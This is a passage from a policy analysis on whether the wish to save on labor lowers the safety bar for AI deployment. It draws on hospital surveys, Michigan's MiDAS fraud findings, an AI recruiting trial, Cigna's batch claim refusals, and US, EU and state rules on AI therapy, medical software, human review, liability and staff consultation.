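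For 2024, Healthcare Dive reports that 82 percent of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated it for accuracy, 74 percent had evaluated it for bias, and 79 percent had evaluated or monitored it after launch. Most of the apparent rise from 61 to 82 percent probably comes from a difference in how hospitals were counted, because the federal government's own figures for accuracy and bias checks were roughly steady between 2023 and 2024. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which also uses the hospital survey, counts a hospital as evaluating its models only if it did so for most or all of them. A hospital that checked two models out of ten would not meet that definition but could meet a looser one. Under either definition, hospitals report their own evaluations, and a brief evaluation counts the same as a serious one.

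Monitoring is also weak outside hospitals. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites research in which fewer than half of organizations, and 9 percent of small firms, actively monitored the AI systems they had in use. It also cites a finding that only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch.

Outsource Accelerator reports that hospitals less often checked administrative tools, such as those that automate billing, on local data. This fits the labor-cost motive, because billing is clerical work that software can take over completely. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that scheduling and billing were among the fastest-growing uses of predictive AI. But a hospital can correct a wrong bill, so a lower bar for billing may be reasonable.

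The hospital surveys show that poor testing can occur without a labor-cost motive, but they don't rule out that the motive makes it more common. Nobody has published the share of staff-replacing tools that hospitals fail to test. If it were 60 percent, compared with 39 percent for equally risky tools that assist staff, the motive could account for at most the 21-point difference.

### Injuries, airline accidents and the pressure to save

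Economists have studied cost pressure and safety for much longer in industries where the law requires companies to record harm. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, combined injury records from US workplaces with stock analysts' profit forecasts for each company. A manager has more to gain from a small saving when the company is about to fall slightly short of its forecast than when it is far above or below it.

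Injury and illness rates were about 5 to 15 percent higher when companies met or just beat the forecast than when they missed it or beat it comfortably. If 4 in 100 workers normally got hurt in a year, that would mean another 0.2 to 0.6 injured workers per 100. Caskey and Ozel also found the pattern when they compared the same company in different years, so it isn't just that companies in dangerous industries tend to land near their forecasts.

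The difference was larger where fewer workers belonged to unions and where a company's insurance premiums depended less on its injury claims. This fits the model of testing time, since both conditions reduce what an injury costs the employer. However, the study did not use random assignment, and a busy quarter could raise both profits and injuries.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines later had more accidents and incidents, particularly the smaller ones. Flying still became much safer over the period, so better aircraft and strict regulation evidently outweighed any effect of low profits. The weaker result for the largest airlines suggests that financial pressure doesn't always reduce safety.

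Both studies make it more plausible that an organization under pressure to save will spend less on preventing harm, including harm from AI. But they are about cost pressure in general rather than the wish to save on labor in particular. An airline with low profits may put off maintenance without replacing any mechanics, and a profitable bank may take its time automating its call center. The hospital data also fit this broader explanation, because hospitals with less money tested less.

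### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency became notorious because its system failed, so it is not a randomly chosen case. But unlike most failures, this one has a known error rate, because the state later reviewed the decisions. In October 2013 the agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system costing about $47 million that looked for fraud in benefit claims and could issue findings without human involvement. Around the same time, according to press accounts, the agency cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff.

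MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' records. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden wages. The system sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer checked, and could treat a missing reply as a sign of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest.

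The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings in 2015. Its completed review, from 2017, covered 62,784 cases:

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

A better-known figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated cases.

Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the table doesn't prove that adding a person halved the error rate. But a process that wrongly accuses people in 44 percent of cases is a poor safeguard, and much of the human review seems to have been nominal. The agency could have discovered this before launch by running MiDAS on a few hundred old claims that experienced investigators had already decided.

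Saving on labor was probably part of the reason for the system, but the agency also stood to make money from the findings. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from about $3 million to more than $60 million. The Michigan case is therefore strong evidence that the safety bar was very low, but it is only a weak basis for judging which motive lowered it.

### A fair test that the AI passed

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested AI as a full replacement for human recruiters in one task, the job interview. Working with a recruitment company that was filling customer service jobs in the Philippines, they randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and a standardized test before deciding whom to hire.

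Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.7 percent received an offer, compared with 8.7 percent of those assigned to a person, although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would give worse results. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 percent more likely to start a job and 17 percent more likely to stay in it for at least 30 days. When applicants could choose, 78 percent picked the AI. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, and those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination about half as often.

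About 5 percent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and about 7 percent ran into technical problems. The AI group's results include these applicants, so the comparison reflects the harm these problems did to the results.

The recruitment company stood to save a lot of interviewers' time, yet it let researchers measure quality on real applicants, which is evidence against the claim that labor savings always lower the safety bar. But as in the Swedish mammography trial, people still made the final decision, so neither study shows what happens when AI decides alone.

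Unlike news reports, which overrepresent failures, published field experiments may overrepresent successes. A company is unlikely to invite economists to measure a system it expects to do badly, and companies that do invite them probably test more carefully than most.

### A study that could isolate the motive

The data so far support the claims that employers often cut jobs before they know whether AI can do the work, and that organizations short of money or expertise tend to check less. They do not establish that saving on wages lowers the safety bar more than making the same amount of money in any other way.

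To isolate the labor-cost motive, researchers need something that changes the wages at stake without changing the system or its risks, such as an increase in the minimum wage. Suppose a vendor sells call centers in many states two products, one that answers customers and one that only suggests replies to staff. When some states raise the minimum wage, the first product saves more per month, while the second saves little extra. If call centers in those states then launch the first product on weaker evidence but test the second as before, the labor-cost motive is the most likely reason. Comparing the two products within the same company also helps rule out bad management and a general shortage of money as explanations.

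Comparing workplaces with and without union agreements against layoffs may not isolate the effect of wanting to save on labor, because a union strong enough to win such an agreement may also push for better testing.

In the earlier worked example, a 10 percent rise in wages shortens testing from 1.6 months to 1.4 and raises the chance that a serious fault remains from 22.5 to 24.5 percent. If testing times typically differed by about a month between deployers, the study would need roughly 540 deployers in each group to detect that drop in testing time reliably. Researchers should also give every system the same hidden set of test questions on launch day, because a company can test for less time and still test better. Vendors hold most of the necessary records but have little reason to share them.

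An experiment with managers would be cheaper. Researchers could show several hundred managers the same test results for a system and ask whether they would launch it now or test it for another three months. Half would learn that the system saves $400,000 a month in wages, and the other half that it brings in $400,000 a month in new sales. If both groups were equally likely to launch now, the danger would come from the size of the reward, and saved wages would matter only as one source of it. Managers may answer more cautiously in an experiment than they would with a budget to meet, but that should affect both groups about equally.

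## Which rules hold the bar up when savings push it down

Lawmakers can raise the safety bar without knowing whether saved wages tempt deployers more than other rewards do. A rule can remove the saving, require evidence, make the deployer keep some staff, or make it pay for more of the damage. In the earlier example, a deployer that would save $400,000 a month in wages and lose $4 million from a serious fault tested for 1.6 months. The table shows how long the same deployer would test under each kind of rule.

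| Rule | Months of testing | Chance that a fault remains at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 22.5% |
| The deployer must keep 20 of the 80 staff | 2.1 | 17.5% |
| The deployer must get the chance of a fault down to 5% | 4.6 | 5% |
| The deployer pays for all $20 million of damage | 4.8 | 4.5% |
| Staff keep the task, so there are no wages to save | 6.0 | 2.5% |

Keeping 20 people seems to do little, but the table doesn't count how they could limit the damage from a fault. The figures also assume that deployers obey the rules, and a deployer with this much to save has good reason to look for a way around them.

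### Reserving therapy for licensed people

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* has prohibited AI therapy since August 2025. A licensed professional must conduct any therapy provided or advertised to the public. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but using it for notes requires the client's written consent if they record sessions. They may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, detect emotions or make treatment decisions on its own. A clinic can therefore save some labor on paperwork, but it can't replace the therapist.

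The act exempts peer support, religious counseling and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. It is hard to tell whether the act would have stopped Tessa, NEDA's eating disorder chatbot. NEDA offered it as a prevention program, which sounds like self-help, but the act's definition of therapy includes services that "improve" someone's mental health.

IDFPR, the state regulator that enforces the act, says it can investigate any suspected violation (IDFPR, 2025), but the Daily Herald reports that in practice it will rely on complaints. That is a weakness, because a user who likes a chatbot's bad advice won't complain about it. The fine is at most $10,000 per violation, so the deployer in the example could pay 40 fines out of one month's savings. But the act doesn't define what counts as one violation, and if every conversation counted, a busy chatbot could reach 40 violations within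 minutes.

In IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, the University of Illinois law professor doubts that the fine is large enough to deter companies but notes that some apps have already left the state.

Other states have followed. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Nevada, which acted in 2025, brings the total to seven. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, calls these laws bans, but the label fits some of them poorly. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a guide on an app maker's website, describes Tennessee's law as a single sentence about advertising. A company there could presumably offer the same chatbot if it stopped calling it a mental health professional. Nevada's law goes further and forbids systems programmed to do what would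 count as professional mental health care if a person did it (DLA Piper, 2025).

A ban also has a downside for people who then get no service. The therapy app Ash blocks users in Illinois, while general chatbots such as ChatGPT remain available because their makers don't market them as therapy. *People are talking to this AI startup’s cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) quotes Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association, who points to a national shortage of providers and high costs. Someone who can't find a therapist may therefore move from a specialized app to a general one, and that could be better or worse for them. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws, rejects the idea that a shortage justifies giving a bot to people with serious illness.

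Bans can also discourage careful testing. A team at Dartmouth College ran a randomized trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot, in people with anxiety, depression or eating disorders. A person monitored every conversation. After eight weeks, users had meaningfully fewer symptoms than people who didn't use it. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the team's research, told Shastri that Illinois offered no clear way to prove that an app is safe and effective. A company has little commercial reason to pay for a trial if no result can get its app permission to launch. A supervised waiver like the one Utah gave Doctronic would at least let a good result count toward that permission.

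Utah permits mental health chatbots too. It requires them to disclose that they are AI and, according to Moen, gives a company a legal defense if it has filed a safety policy with the state. The defense rewards preparation, but writing a good policy costs much less than running a trial. The maximum fine is only $2,500 per violation.

California's legislature passed its own version of the Illinois ban with only one vote against it in the final rounds, but the governor vetoed it on September 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903*. The bill's sponsors included associations of therapists and psychologists and the union in the Kaiser dispute, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *SB 903*. These groups know the work well, and they also benefit if the law reserves it for their members.

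### Evidence before launch, and how a human can lower it

US law requires more evidence for medical software that acts alone than for much of the software that advises a clinician. Since 2016, some advisory software has not counted as a medical device, so its maker doesn't need FDA authorization. To qualify for this exemption, the software must not analyze medical images or signals, and it must advise a health care professional rather than a patient. It must also let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't "rely primarily" on the recommendation, a phrase Hooper Lundy quotes from the statute.

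Software that makes the diagnosis itself can't meet these conditions. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs without a specialist, had to pass a trial before the FDA authorized it in 2018. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They required in advance that the system detect more than 85 percent of cases and correctly clear more than 82.5 percent of people without the disease. It scored 87 and 91 percent. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, by contrast, set no passing scores.

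The FDA relaxed its rules for advisory software on January 6, 2026, in revised guidance that Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes. Such software previously had to offer a list of options to stay outside the device rules. The agency now says it won't enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the other conditions hold. Arnold & Porter (2026) point out that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate." On January 7, the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

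There is a reasonable case for the change, since padding a list with worse options helps nobody. The FDA has also kept some limits. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* gives the example of software that predicts heart disease from established data such as blood pressure and smoking history, which can stay outside the device rules unless it predicts an imminent event. Still, a doctor can accept a single recommendation with just a click, without the little thought it takes to choose from a list.

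If software needs less evidence when a doctor reviews its recommendations, keeping a doctor formally in charge can be the cheapest legal way to automate the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software recommends the wrong drug for 40 of every 1,000 patients. A doctor with ten minutes for each patient catches 30 of these errors, so 10 patients get the wrong drug. A doctor with ten seconds catches 4, so 36 do. That is almost as many as if the software had prescribed alone, but the vendor may have avoided the evidence that software acting alone would need, and the hospital pays for only ten seconds of a doctor's time per patient.

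The exemption depends on how the vendor intends the software to be used, but the vendor doesn't control how many patients a hospital gives each doctor. A vendor could honestly design for careful review and sell to a hospital that leaves no time for it. Requiring a trial for every reference tool would be excessive, because doctors have long used handbooks and calculators. The exemption would make more sense if it depended on evidence of how well doctors work with the software at the pace the hospital plans. A hospital could measure this by planting known errors among the software's recommendations and counting how many its doctors catch.

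The EU's AI Act puts duties on both the vendor and the deployer of a "high-risk" system. The category includes systems that decide on public benefits, rank emergency calls or screen job applicants, so it would cover a system like Michigan's. For a customer service assistant like Klarna's, the Act generally requires little more than disclosing that it is AI. Article 9 requires the vendor to test a high-risk system before selling it, using metrics and thresholds set in advance. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. It doesn't generally require the deployer to test the system on its own customers or patients, a check that many US hospitals skip.

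The act has a similar loophole. A listed system can avoid the high-risk category if it only prepares a decision for a person or otherwise doesn't materially influence the outcome, unless it profiles people. A vendor might describe its software as preparatory even when the person making the final decision approves nearly everything. The act requires overseers to know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, but only for systems that remain in the category.

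These duties, originally due to apply from August 2026, were also delayed by an EU amendment that took effect on July 27, according to Cooley. They will now apply to the high-risk uses listed in the act from December 2, 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. AI in products already covered by EU safety law has until August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the other changes, including new prohibitions. A company that replaces staff today with a system for one of the listed uses therefore has almost a year before it must show the evidence.

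Independent audits could make required evidence more trustworthy. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California has joined Connecticut and Virginia in setting up a state-recognized framework for such audits. Their reliability will depend largely on who picks and pays the auditor, because an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

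### Required review at Cigna

A legal duty of human review can achieve very little, as the case of Cigna, a large US health insurer, shows. Many states require a doctor to examine a claim before an insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a system called PxDx that checked the test or procedure on each claim and the patient's diagnosis against Cigna's list. The system marked mismatches for refusal, and a doctor signed off on them in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

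At that speed, the 300,000 reviews took about 100 hours. At three minutes each, they would have taken 15,000 hours, or about 47 doctors working full time for the two months. So nominal review saved a lot of expensive labor. Cigna also saved on the claims themselves, which is a separate motive. When it considered adding one nerve test to the system in 2014, it expected to save about $2.4 million a year in medical costs and thought only 5 percent of patients would appeal.

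Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software rather than AI, that it sped up payment for common and fairly cheap tests, and that patients had already received their care. The last point is true, but a refusal still leaves the patient with the bill. A better argument for handling claims in batches is that if 5,000 claims have the same mismatch, a doctor who reads each file may learn little more than one who carefully checks the rule. But then somebody has to test the rule, for example by fully reviewing a random sample of the refusals. The duty to review every case didn't require such a test, and patients' claims were refused without one and without a real review.

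Cigna members sued the company in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case but let other claims proceed, including one that Cigna had broken its promise to have a medical director decide on medical necessity. The judge ruled on whether those claims were legally sufficient, not on whether Cigna had wrongly refused anyone's insurance claim.

Newer laws try to specify what the review must involve. California's SB 947, signed in September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). A manager who clicked through a batch without opening a file would struggle to meet that standard. Another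 new California law protects the right of doctors and other licensed providers to use their own judgment when AI tools are used in a patient's care, as *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports. This gives reviewers authority but not time. A regulator could check whether reviewers have enough time by asking for the median seconds per decision and the share of recommendations they overturn, which most software already records.

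### A right to reach a person

Customers can also do some of the checking if they can reach someone able to correct a mistake. Spain passed a customer service law in December 2025 that forbids large companies from relying on automated answers alone. Customers can ask for a person, and companies must answer 95 percent of calls within three minutes on average. Companies have a year to adapt.

California's version of the right to a human agent starts on January 1, 2027. It applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue that offer customers in the state a chatbot (Faisal, *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*, 2026). A customer who asks for a person should get one within 15 minutes or a callback within one business day. Businesses must "try" to meet the 15-minute limit, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service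 Handoffs* (2026). This seems adequate for a question about a refund, but someone who discovers on a Friday evening that a thief is using their card may have to wait until Monday for the callback.

Congress has moved more slowly. In 2025, senators from both parties introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which would let callers ask for a human agent in the United States. In *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, Elliott (2026) was still complaining in August that the federal government had left some consumers stuck with chatbots.

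A customer's right to talk to a person makes a bad chatbot more expensive for the company that uses it. Suppose a company receives 100,000 chats a month, 10 percent of customers ask for a person, and each of those conversations takes ten minutes. The company needs about 10 agents. If a poor chatbot raises the share to 20 percent, it needs about 21. The right also makes the company keep some human agents as a fallback. But it helps only customers who suspect that something is wrong. Someone who gets a confident but incorrect answer about a due date has no reason to ask for a person. Even if they do ask, an agent who can only read from the same system may repeat the mistake.

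### Making the deployer pay

Liability is attractive because it lets the deployer choose the cheapest way to prevent harm. But the injured person usually has to notice the harm, prove what caused it and afford a lawsuit. Moen found no right for individuals to sue in the Illinois, Nevada or Utah laws on AI and mental health. Fines can partly make up for this. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, for instance, Ofcom can fine a platform without waiting for an injured user to sue.

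The EU's Product Liability Directive covers products sold from December 9, 2026, and explicitly includes software. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm and some damage to property without proving that anyone was careless. They cannot use it to recover a refused benefit or a lost refund. Liability falls mainly on the company that makes the product, so a deployer that buys a chatbot and dismisses its staff may not be liable under the directive unless it substantially changes the software. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, including claims against deployers, but withdrew it in 2025.

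In the United States, buying an AI system doesn't necessarily protect the deployer from liability. Lawyers at McDermott warn in Law360's *State AI Safety Laws Raise New Liabilities For Healthcare Cos* that health companies using other firms' AI tools face new duties and possible consumer protection claims under state laws.

Many insurers have become wary of covering such claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

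An exclusion can raise or lower the safety bar, depending on how much money the deployer has. In the earlier example, a policy that covered everything above $500,000 led the deployer to launch without testing. Without that policy, the deployer would again face its own $4 million loss and would test for 1.6 months. But a company with only $1 million can't lose more than that, however much harm it does. Testing in the example is worth its cost only if the deployer could lose more than $1.8 million, so this company would launch without testing, and the people it hurt might get very little. A law requiring insurance would help those people, and it would also raise the bar if insurers charged less for well-tested systems.

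Some insurers already link coverage to tests. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It assesses each system before insuring it, so a deployer can't buy the policy without having its system's performance measured. The policy can pay when performance later falls well below that level. An insurer will mostly care about the errors that lead to claims, though.

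### Asking the staff before the change

Employers in some countries must consult their staff before introducing AI. In Germany, an employer has to tell the works council, an elected body of employees, about planned uses of AI and discuss the effects on jobs. The council can also have an expert assess the system at the employer's expense. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, France, ordered a company to suspend several AI tools because it had started using them before its works council finished its consultation. The company said it was only running a pilot. The ruling protects staff from a decision that managers have already made, but it could also discourage early pilots, which can give both sides better evidence to discuss.

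The EU's AI Act itself requires less. An employer that uses a high-risk system at work must inform the affected workers and their representatives beforehand, but the act doesn't add a duty to consult them. California's SB 951 applies even later, once an employer has decided on mass layoffs. Xinhua reports that employers must add information about AI to the required layoff notice if automation wholly or substantially caused the cuts. The notice comes too late to improve a launch, but it could give researchers dates to compare with companies' test results.

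Staff often have evidence about a system's readiness that managers lack. They know which questions customers word badly, which forms are usually wrong and when a caller who says "no" means "yes." At Commonwealth Bank, they also knew that calls were increasing, and the case at the Fair Work Commission gave them a way to make the bank consider that evidence. Such knowledge can change how long a deployer tests. In the worked example, a vendor's overly optimistic estimate cuts testing from 1.6 months to 0.2 and doubles the chance of a remaining fault from 22.5 to 45 percent. Staff who corrected the estimate would restore the full 1.6 months of testing and bring the chance of a fault back to 22.5 percent.

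Staff also have jobs to protect, so a manager who simply asks them whether a system is ready should expect many to say no. Some unions are open about protecting jobs. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) describes its support for several of the new California laws as part of a fight against "replacement by artificial intelligence." Business groups have their own interests, and the state's chamber of commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951 over compliance costs and possible penalties.

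Asking staff for test cases is more useful. People who expect to lose their jobs to a system will probably look harder for its faults than anyone else, and their motive doesn't affect whether a fault is real. Staff could choose 200 difficult past cases and keep them from the vendor. The system and a group of experienced employees would then answer them, and outside experts would grade the answers without knowing which came from the system. The deployer would also need a random sample of ordinary cases, because a system can fail half of a difficult set and still do better than people overall.

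Consultation duties usually cover only an employer's own staff, so even a strict one might have missed the suppliers' agents who answered Klarna's customers.
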